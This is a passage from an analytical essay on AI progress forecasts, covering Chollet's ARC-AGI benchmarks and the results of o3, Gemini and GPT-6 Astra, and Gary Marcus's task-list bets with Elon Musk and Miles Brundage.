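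On this definition, pretraining can make a model far more skilful without making it more intelligent. In a June 2024 interview with Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet said that scaling up deep learning would keep producing gains but would not lead to AGI. He argued that the world keeps changing, so nobody can train a model in advance on everything it will encounter.

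The test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, an input and its output. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In one public puzzle, each input is a three-by-three grid with some cells coloured and the rest black. The output is a nine-by-nine grid made of nine blocks, one for each input cell. Each block is a copy of the whole input if its cell is coloured, and entirely black otherwise.

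A puzzle like this takes people about 30 seconds on average. It requires only what Chollet calls core knowledge, which children have by age four and which includes counting, symmetry and the idea of an object. Every puzzle is meant to have its own rule, so that a solver can't look up the answer. Chollet told Patel that ordinary people scored about 85%. Patel wasn't sure they were ordinary, since Chollet had recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks.

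### What Chollet said would change his mind

Patel's interview marked the launch of the ARC Prize, a competition that Chollet set up with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. The prize pool was over $1 million, including $500,000 for the first team to reach 85%. Entries had to run offline, within 12 hours, on one fairly old graphics chip. These limits ruled out the largest LLMs, which were about a thousand times the size of the model that held the top score at the time, 35%. The foundation behind the prize, also called ARC Prize, has therefore tested the leading laboratories' models separately.

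Patel asked whether LLMs would be on track for AGI if the biggest one scored 80% within a year. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that this would happen, but when Patel asked again later, he answered, "Quite possibly, yes," provided that nobody had trained the model on data meant to anticipate the test. He said someone could generate hundreds of millions of similar puzzles, and enough of them would overlap with the real ones for the model to solve those from memory. He called that cheating, but he did not object to letting the model run code.

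He also said, more generally, that he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the spot to a task unlike anything in its training data.

The 80% criterion has a measure, a threshold and a date, which is more than most critics of scaling have offered. Its weakness is the condition about training data, which outsiders can't check because laboratories don't publish what they train on. The "critical mass" criterion has no number or date.

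The two sides disagreed most sharply about what was missing. Patel said that his friends who believed in scaling did not think pretraining was enough either. They expected labs to add reward training that reinforced lines of reasoning ending in correct answers, which they thought would be fairly straightforward and take a couple of years. Chollet replied that the reasoning part was "the very hard and unobvious part". He described an LLM as a huge curve fitted to data, able to generalise only to things close to that data. Going further, he said, would require "a different type of model", built around a search through possible programs, with neural networks suggesting where to look.

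### Six months later

Plain LLMs had made almost no progress on the puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much more capable model, scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 the foundation tested o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on 100 puzzles that it keeps off the public internet. Chollet reported the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 scored 75.7%. With 1,024 attempts and about 172 times the computing power, it scored 87.5%, roughly halving its failures. The foundation later estimated that the cheaper run cost $26 a puzzle and the expensive one $4,560. Chollet estimated that paying a person would cost about $5 a puzzle.

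An AI system had therefore passed 80% in half the time Patel had proposed. Chollet quickly praised the result, writing that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". He described o3 as able to adapt to tasks it had never encountered, which is very close to what he had said in June would change his mind. He changed his mind about o3 but not about scaled-up LLMs. He thought the result showed that "architecture is everything" and that no amount of extra computing power would have enabled GPT-4 to match it.

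It was unclear whether o3's pass was fair by Chollet's own condition. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles. The public set is meant for training, and using it is far from generating millions of similar puzzles, but the foundation hadn't tested a version without this training and couldn't say how much it helped. A more serious problem was that other methods could also beat the test. A combination of many small competition entries could by then score 81% on private puzzles, and trying out large numbers of short programs had reached up to 50% years earlier. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 by any system was therefore weaker evidence of intelligence than Chollet had hoped.

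In what he called speculation, Chollet suggested that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning while a second model judged them. This would have been similar to the program search he had recommended. DeepSeek's R1, published a month later, made his explanation less convincing because it worked without a separate search program.

### The second version

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but required longer chains of rules, and people took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The previous December, Chollet had predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the new test even with a lot of computing power. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April scored about 3%, far below that.

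ARC Prize reported that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. The winners, from the chipmaker Nvidia, trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on generated puzzles, then trained it further during the test. Generating puzzles to train on comes close to what Chollet had called cheating the year before. The rules allowed it, which makes sense if the purpose is to encourage new ideas, but it makes the winning score hard to interpret as a measure of intelligence as Chollet defines it.

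The large commercial models then overtook the small ones. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a reasoning model, scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2025, and an upgraded version scored 84.6% in February 2026, eleven months after the benchmark's release.

The ARC Prize Foundation doubts that these scores mean what they seem to. Its paper on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a laboratory could repeatedly have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, until little in the real test was new to it. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both earlier versions, perhaps unintentionally. As evidence, it cites a passage of Gemini 3's reasoning in which the model wrote that green was 3 and magenta was 6. ARC uses this code for colours, but the foundation's prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

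The passage shows that Gemini's training data included ARC puzzles. There was already little doubt about this, because Chollet had pointed out in 2024 that the public puzzles were on the code-sharing site GitHub and that models train on GitHub. The passage doesn't show that Google had also trained Gemini on enough generated puzzles to cover the space of possible ones. Google may have done so, but the suspicion rests mainly on how easy it would be.

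The foundation also had a theory about the limits of reasoning models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on that year's competition, describes their performance as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, reasoning models can automate a field if they already know enough about it and there is an exact way to check their answers, whereas human reasoning has no such limits. The benchmark was a chance to test this theory, since models know little about its tasks in advance and get very sparse feedback.

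### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels that build on what the player has learned. The designers rejected any level that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts. Only 25 of the games are public. The others are harder and deliberately different, to make training on games similar to the public ones less useful.

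The score depends on how many actions a player needs, which makes it the closest of the three tests to Chollet's definition. If $h$ is the number of actions in the human baseline for a level and $a$ is the number the AI took, the AI's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level, and one that takes four times as many gets about 6%. The foundation stops the AI at five times the baseline. The cap of 1.15 limits the reward for finding a shortcut that people missed. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that plays the first three as efficiently as the human baseline and then gets stuck scores 40%.

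To set the baseline, the foundation recruited 486 members of the public, had ten of them try each game for the first time, and counted their actions. For each level it took roughly the middle result among the people who finished. Excluding people who gave up makes the baseline more demanding than an average person's performance. The 100% human score in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) means only that at least two of the ten people could finish each game, which was the foundation's condition for keeping a game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the foundation's records to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

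When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, covers 160 recorded games by two newer models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, which did no better. The models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 found within six moves that one key turned a container and another made it pour or dip paint, but it never worked out that it should use them together to copy a picture in the corner. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Frogger. Sometimes a model won a level by luck, then got stuck on the next because it kept the same mistaken theory of the game.

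### Why one model has two scores

The software that connected the models to the games caused part of the trouble. The foundation had deliberately used the same plain harness for every model. It kept the model's visible replies from turn to turn but discarded its private reasoning, and it dropped the oldest part of a game's record when the record grew beyond 175,000 characters. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every move. Its researchers switched on two settings that the company uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

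The foundation had good reason to distrust harnesses. In one early trial, a harness from Duke University raised an Anthropic model's score on one game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another. The researchers' strategies had helped the model on some games without making it better at games in general. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of it. He accepted general settings that any customer could use, provided that people reported the settings and the cost.

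OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after he had stated this rule. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on 55 private games in both the standard harness and a new one, the Provider Adapter, which keeps Astra's reasoning between steps and summarises long games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
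| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts, matters a great deal in the standard harness but hardly at all in the adapter. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with the maximum. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the standard-harness run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098. A human tester cost the foundation about $13 a game.

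Constantin also corrected a widely repeated comparison, which had appeared in the publication that ran the article. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the lower figure came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large jump between two models released only months apart.

Constantin's headline goes too far, though. The adapter contains no strategies for the games and only lets Astra keep its earlier reasoning. People also remember their reasoning as they play, so the adapter is fairer for comparing Astra with people, while the standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models. The foundation now publishes both scores, but it also says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which Astra hasn't done.

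In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize acknowledged that before the launch its researchers had expected even an AI that could finish the games to need much more exploration than a person, so that efficiency would still distinguish AI from people. They found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

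This result should trouble a sceptic who holds Chollet's view more than any other in the series. His definition makes efficiency the essence of intelligence, the foundation chose the measure and collected the human data itself, and its prediction failed within six months. A sceptic could reply that the score counts actions inside a game and leaves out Astra's vast experience from training, which the 2019 formula puts in the denominator. A sceptic could also reply that OpenAI may have trained Astra on many similar games. The foundation's account gives no evidence on this, and only OpenAI could settle it.

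### Whether scaling passed or failed

People who credit scaling can point out that every system that beat an ARC test at the leading laboratories was an LLM that had gone through further training. Chollet had said that a different type of model was needed, but the laboratories succeeded without one. The believers in scaling whom Patel quoted in 2024 had said that reward training on lines of reasoning was missing and that laboratories would soon add it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months after the interview. On this view, the problem Chollet had called very hard and unobvious seems to have been mainly a matter of engineering and computing power.

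The case against scaling rests on what happened before reward training. From GPT-3 to GPT-4o, developers spent four years enlarging and improving pretrained models, and scores on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles children can do, rose by five points. The size of the 2024 models doesn't fully explain this result. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the newest LLMs without reasoning still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after nearly two more years of development and even though their training data could easily have included the public puzzles. Nobody can rule out that a model a thousand times larger would succeed. But the strong scaling claim of 2020 was that this kind of ability would emerge from scaling up pretraining with little else, and it didn't emerge on the test that the claim's best-known critic proposed.

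Each side is right about a different part of what Chollet said in 2024. He said that pretraining alone would not produce a system that could adapt to new problems, and the evidence supports him. He also said that researchers would need a different type of model, which turned out to be wrong, or at least his own tests did not require one. The weak form fits the whole record, but it would have fit equally well if the new method had taken longer to arrive.

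Amodei's broad version of the scaling hypothesis, which counts reward training as another kind of scaling, passes the test easily. But passing is only weak evidence for it, because its holders could have explained away GPT-3's 0% by saying that the right training hadn't come along yet. The believers in Patel's interview deserve more credit for their success because they took more of a risk, saying which method would work and roughly when.

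To support his view, Chollet can still point to how the successful systems work. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote notes to itself in a compact, code-like shorthand, recording where objects were and which moves should follow. When testers gave it a place to run code, it wrote small programs for each game. In a maze game with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat, and then added a model of how the patrols moved. Chollet had said in 2024 that any solution would need to build new programs, and this looks a lot like that. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued for AI with explicit symbolic models of the world, claimed vindication in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

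But Chollet had expected researchers to build the program search themselves and use neural networks to guide it. Astra's tendency to write programs seems to have come from its training, which is how supporters of scaling have always expected abilities to appear. The resemblance therefore supports Chollet's account of what intelligence does more than it supports his account of how to build it.

We can't tell from Astra how much of the credit belongs to scale. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning (reward training) and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed. A laboratory could test this by giving two models the same reward training, one built on a small pretrained network and the other on a large one, and running both on private games in the same harness. If the large network made most of the difference, pretraining would have mattered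 after all, as the foundation on which the new method works. Only a handful of companies could afford to do this at Astra's scale.

### Whether the target moved

The dates mostly contradict the common complaint that Chollet brings out a harder test whenever AI passes the last one. He told Patel in June 2024, half a year before o3's result, that ARC-AGI-1 had flaws and that he wanted to release a second version. When o3 passed, he wrote that the second version had been in development since 2022 and that the foundation had started on a third. The foundation released a preview of the third in July 2025, while the best scores on the second were still low.

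He also did not promise that a pass would mean AGI. In the same interview he said that a solution trained only on core knowledge would probably be a huge milestone but not necessarily AGI, and after o3 he repeated that passing "does not equate to achieving AGI". When Astra came out, ARC Prize said it had made clear at the launch of the third version that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Those words aren't in the launch announcement or the paper, but the paper calls the gap between AI and human intelligence "definitionally a moving target", which makes the same policy fairly clear.

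He did change how much weight he gave to a pass. In 2019 he presented ARC as a fair way to compare the general intelligence of machines and people. In 2024 he thought that an LLM scoring 80% would "quite possibly" put us on track for AGI. After o3 he called the test a research tool for directing attention to unsolved problems. A reader who took the 2019 paper literally would have expected a human-level score by a machine to mean more than that.

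The policy of replacing each test also has a cost. If the foundation always looks for tasks that people find easy and current AI finds hard, then low scores at launch are guaranteed and tell us almost nothing about scaling. What can tell us something is how long each version lasts:

| Version | Released | Early score | Later score | Time between release and later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3) | 87.5% (o3, high computing power) | 5 years |
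| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 3% (o3) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think) | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Opus 4.6) | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapter (Astra) | 5 months |

There are only three versions of the ARC puzzles, and they differ in kind, so the trend across them can't be used to predict dates. Still, someone who believed that each new version exposed a deep limit of current methods should have expected those limits to last longer than they have.

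Chollet appears to have drawn that conclusion himself. Two days after Astra's release, Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported him saying that progress was twice as fast as he had foreseen and that he had brought forward his forecast for AGI. Few people in this debate have changed their minds so publicly. His position is still well short of OpenAI's. The company introduced Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), while the foundation said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Its researchers argued that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

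The criterion that now matters most comes from Chollet's post on o3, where he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. The criterion has no deadline, and in practice the foundation judges whether it has been met, but one good new test is enough to show that AGI isn't here yet. The foundation is now considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes itself better. Most people can't do either, so a fourth version of ARC along these lines might be a useful measure of AI but would not be evidence of the gap Chollet described. If the foundation could find no other kind of test, then by his standard AGI would have arrived.

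## Gary Marcus's task lists and his bets with Elon Musk and Miles Brundage

The ARC puzzles leave out almost everything that people know. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who claimed vindication when Astra wrote programs to play them, prefers tests from ordinary and professional life, such as following a film, writing a legal brief or cooking in a strange kitchen. Since 2022 he has repeatedly offered to bet that AI will not manage enough of these tasks by a given date. He made several of the offers to Elon Musk, who has not answered. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, agreed in December 2024 to a bet that runs until the end of 2027.

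### The offers to Musk

At the end of May 2022 Musk wrote on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus answered with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, and offered to bet $100,000. He took AGI to mean a system that can adapt to many kinds of problem and is at least as resourceful and dependable as a person. With the computer scientist Ernest Davis he had turned this into five predictions. In 2029, they said, AI would not be able to:

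- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert
- convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

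Musk would win if AI did at least three of the five tasks. Marcus added in June 2024 that one system had to do all three, because three separate systems would not be general.

The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, others joined, and the pool reached $500,000 within days. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, reported that Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, had offered to host the bet on his website. Some people who expected AGI liked the terms. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, tweeted that passing the tests would be real progress. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said he was happy with Marcus's definition, but Musk did not reply.

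Musk may have passed up a good bet, since he needed only three tasks and could have won without the cooking task. By January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. The same page, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, lists 99% for the novel and 90% for the proofs. The single-system rule has also become easier to meet, because one general-purpose model can now read novels, write programs and work on proofs.

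In April 2024 Musk made a bolder forecast, that AI "smarter than any one human" would probably arrive around the end of 2025. Marcus offered him a $1 million bet in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. The *Wall Street Journal* asked Musk's staff about it and got no reply. A few days later, in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus wrote that in Musk's place he would have refused too. He took the forecast to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any person can do, so he needed only one exception to win. He listed fourteen candidates. Seven, including riding a mountain bike and looking after children, needed a body and so had little to do with intellectual work. The other seven all reappeared later in his bet with Brundage.

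The deadline passed without anything like the AI Musk had described. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, rated Musk's forecast "Mostly false" but added that it was hard to judge because AI may be far better than people at one task and worse at the next. In 2025 Musk had said that superintelligence would come that year or "next year for sure". On 31 August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, called this the 2024 forecast with a later date, and said he had again offered a million dollars and received no answer.

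We can't infer much about Musk's beliefs from his silence. Even $10 million is a small sum to him, and the embarrassment of losing publicly would probably have outweighed the benefit of winning. His past forecasts are better evidence. The one for 2025 failed, but his 2022 forecast of AGI by 2029, the most cautious of the four, could still come true.

### The terms of the bet with Brundage

Brundage worked at OpenAI for six years, finally as senior adviser on its readiness for AGI, and left in October 2024. On 30 December he and Marcus published their terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. They took the tasks from Marcus's earlier lists but dropped the physical ones, because progress in hardware is hard to predict and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. He wins if AI can do eight of these ten by the end of 2027:

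| Task | What judges can check | What they must judge for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new mainstream film without reading reviews, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers, and explain the characters and the twist | Invented events, spoilers | Humour, motives |
| 2. Do much the same for new novels, going beyond the literal text | Facts of the plot | Interpretation |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | False statements, length | Quality |
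| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Time taken, puzzles solved | Which games to use, what the basics are |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Whether each case exists | Persuasiveness |
| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or with a non-expert, without just gluing libraries together | Length, test results | Difficulty, what counts as a bug |
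| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | How much people helped | Nearly everything else |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human help | How much people helped | Nearly everything else |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human help | Whether the result holds up | Its importance |
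| 10. Convert published proofs into a form a computer can check | Whether the computer accepts the proof | Whether it proves the original theorem |

If AI can do eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel that both men agree on will decide, with broad discretion and months to deliberate if necessary. It will judge whether each task was technically feasible by the deadline with modest resources, suggested as $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work, so a task can count even if nobody has built a product that does it. Developers may adapt a system to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

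Marcus and Brundage have since amended the terms. The biographies and obituaries must now match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. The two men also narrowed the proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it with Davis. AI must convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right, but the proofs may quote only results that are already in libraries of formal mathematics or are covered in a limited number of additional pages of reading. In June 2026 the terms still listed the page limit as "TBA".

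It also named no judges, though the three-year bet was already eighteen months old. Marcus told a reader in the comments that he was not a judge. The delay matters because the terms leave so much for the panel to decide. The bet would have been much more informative if judges had published their films, games and pass marks in 2025, because both sides could then have committed themselves before seeing how good the systems became.

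### What the odds imply

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he breaks even if the chance that AI will do eight tasks is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Marcus breaks even if the chance that AI falls short is the remaining 9%. They later added a warning that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them. The warning is correct, since the odds set only a lower limit on Marcus's confidence that AI will fall short.

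In January 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, which put Brundage's expected loss at about $16,300. According to the terms, though, the purpose of the bet is to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions. Both men have promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so $22,000 will go to charity, with the winner choosing where.

The promise leaves the break-even probability at 91% but makes losing less painful. Suppose Brundage thinks Marcus's charity does 80% as much good per dollar as his own. Then losing costs him the equivalent of $4,000, and winning gains him $400. If he valued the two charities equally, he would risk only his reputation and could offer any odds.

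The list makes 91% look very high. Brundage wins only if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks, and three of them call for work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, so AI has to do at least one of those three. Even if it were certain to do the other seven, each of the three would need a probability of about 55% to give a 91% chance of at least one success. That assumes they are independent, and the figure would be higher if they tend to succeed or fail together. One reader commented under the announcement that Marcus probably had "a good deal", because these three tasks require more than AGI.

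### Proofs and code

Task 10 has the clearest result, because a program checks every step. The strongest evidence that AI can do it came in late 2026, when Anthropic reported that AI agents had written a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which depends on far more mathematics than the bet's rule on quoted results would allow. AI's ability to convert hard proofs into a form a computer can check is therefore no longer in doubt, but the bet requires 20 successes out of 20. A system that converts 95% of such papers would pass with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. It would need to convert 99.5% to have a 90% chance. Judges would have to choose the papers and decide what to do if a published proof contains a mistake. They would also need a mathematician to confirm that each formal theorem means the same as the original, which the checking program can't do.

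The hard part of task 6 is making the code bug-free, since AI agents already regularly write programs of more than 10,000 lines. If a programmer makes on average one mistake per 1,000 lines, scattered at random, the chance that 10,000 lines contain none is about 1 in 22,000. For a 90% chance of a bug-free program, the rate would have to fall to about one mistake in 95,000 lines. Very few human programmers would pass, so a strict panel would hold AI to a standard well above professional work.

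Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a smaller test of the same kind. A researcher asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to copy the interactive web page of a complex economic model. The copy ran, but it had too many factual errors and missing parts to be usable. The researcher put the chance of success on the first try at 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027. This was one person's project with limited time, whereas agents working under the bet could spend $1 million on testing their own code. But it shows that judges could miss serious errors if they checked only whether a program ran.

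A reader of the bet also complained that 10,000 lines is a poor measure of difficulty. A compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, is much harder to write than a simple website of the same length, and some programming languages fit far more logic into each line than others. The panel could address this by choosing several programs in advance and having outside engineers write hidden tests for each.

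### Briefs and games

Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a brief cites invented cases, but courts still have the problem. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI experts predict what will happen in 2026*, researchers had enough documented hallucination cases to build a benchmark, which they used to track the spread of generative AI in four US state courts. Those cases come from whatever tools people happened to use. A system with a $1 million budget could look up every citation before submitting the brief, so it could probably meet that part of task 5. But a brief can also cite a real case for something the court never decided. The terms mention only hallucinated cases, so the bet's judges would have to decide whether that counts. They could test persuasiveness by asking experienced lawyers to compare briefs without knowing who wrote them.

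In July 2026 ARC Prize could still call the games of ARC-AGI-3 hard for AI, but by September Astra was using fewer moves than the human baseline on most levels. This is good evidence for task 4, because the games were new to Astra and came without instructions. However, they were small and waited for each move, while many commercial games run in real time, show a three-dimensional world and take dozens of hours. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) used a sharper criterion, giving AI about an 80% chance of playing Pokémon, or something as difficult, as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year, with only general-purpose supporting software. Marcus and Brundage wrote "almost any new video game", so the panel must choose a sample of games and a pass mark. It must also decide whether the limit of "a few minutes or hours" for learning a game includes the time a model spends thinking before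 each move while the game waits.

### Films, novels and obituaries

The film and novel tasks in the bet require understanding that ordinary people show every day. At the end of 2025 Taylor thought that AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task. A typical novel now fits easily within what a leading model can take in at once, and the forecasters who gave 99% for 2030 evidently saw no serious obstacle. The film task requires more, because a model has to follow two hours of pictures and sound and recognise jokes that may depend on an actor's expression. Some models, such as Google's Gemini, accept video directly, but a good plot summary would not show that a model had recognised the jokes.

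Both tasks depend on new works, because a system that has seen reviews or trained on them could take its answers from the critics. The judges would have to use material released after the model's training and cut off its internet access. They would also have to decide how many wrong answers to allow, since human viewers misremember plots too. They could use ARC's method of measuring people first, and set the pass mark by having a few dozen ordinary viewers answer the same questions.

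A reader pointed out that people who have seen a film many times can still disagree about it. Marcus replied that the judges have broad discretion and that he wouldn't expect "magic" where a filmmaker has left something open. He would accept an answer that said the question was hard to settle and gave reasons on each side. This is a fair standard, but it makes evasive answers harder to penalize.

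The *New York Times* amendment helped task 3 more than any other, because it gave judges newspaper obituaries to compare with the AI's. Editors could read a mixture of the two without knowing which were which, while researchers checked the facts. It is still unclear which hallucinations count as "obvious". A false claim that someone won an Olympic medal is obvious, but only the family might notice the wrong year for a first marriage. If the panel allowed no errors at all, the newspaper's own obituaries would sometimes fail, since it publishes corrections to them.

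### Prize-winning work

Judging tasks 7 and 8 depends on taste, and expert taste is not very consistent. In 2012 the Pulitzer jury for fiction proposed three novels and the board gave no prize. The AI only has to produce work of that "calibre", not win a prize, and the terms don't specify how to measure it. A reader suggested mixing AI manuscripts with prize-winning ones and asking judges to identify the AI's work. That would test whether AI can imitate such books, but a dull book could pass if the judges guessed wrong. Asking critics to rank the manuscripts by quality would be closer to the terms of the bet.

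The budget creates another difficulty. A system could write thousands of novels for $1 million, but if a human editor then picked out the one good novel, the editor would have done much of the work. To respect the rule on human help, the system would have to choose its own best manuscript. A reader who wanted to bet on Marcus's side also objected that the terms don't mention repeatability, so one lucky result might count. The terms do use the plurals "books" and "screenplays", which suggests more than one, and they require Pulitzer-calibre books in both fiction and non-fiction. Marcus wrote in September 2026 that writing novels at this level was still something only the best people could do. The panel would probably have to commission its own test to settle the matter.

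Brundage's chances have improved most on Task 9. AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, often with little human help. But mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and the judges would have to decide whether a proof is a "scientific discovery" and whether solving an old problem shifts a paradigm. They could not wait for the Nobel committees, which often honour work decades later.

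AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, would probably fail under the bet's terms, because people chose the problem and built the system for that one purpose. Its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, before the bet began, and a reader cited it as a sign that a specialised AI might pass. Marcus had already quoted the biologist Jennifer Listgarten, who called protein structure arguably the only challenge in biology that DeepMind could have tackled so successfully. A general system that picked its own question and answered it would be much stronger evidence.

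### How the forecasts have fared

Within days of announcing the bet, Marcus published *25 AI Predictions for 2025*. He predicted with high confidence that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and said he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved. In September 2025, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave a 28% chance that some AI would do more than four that year, according to Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four "(or maybe any)" and counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct. Taylor also marked the four-task forecast correct.

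The prediction was right, but that is weak evidence about scaling, because someone who fully expected AI to do eight tasks by the end of 2027 could easily have expected fewer than five two years earlier. Only the opposite result would have been informative.

Two reviews of AI forecasts found errors in opposite directions. Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 in her collection had overestimated AI, and warned that people who make striking short-term forecasts tend to be optimists. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at superforecasters, researchers, the public and company leaders over eighteen months, and found that only the leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. The findings are compatible because the bold forecasters who expected progress too soon were far outnumbered by cautious ones who expected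 it too late.

On 2 September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks on the list that AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". OpenAI released Astra the next day, and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed. Even before that, zero was defensible only if solving a task meant that a system had been shown to do all of it reliably. The bet's terms concern what is feasible, which is more favorable to Brundage. In December Marcus told a conference in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and that current systems lack reliability and deep understanding, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

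Brundage said in 2025 that he expected, "very roughly", something clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027. Some forecasters have moved towards him. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is well below the 91% implied by his odds, but the target is harder, since an AI that met it would do all ten tasks and Brundage needs only eight. His odds look less reckless than they did in January 2025, though he would still need a favourable ruling on most of the vague terms.

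### The claim behind the lists

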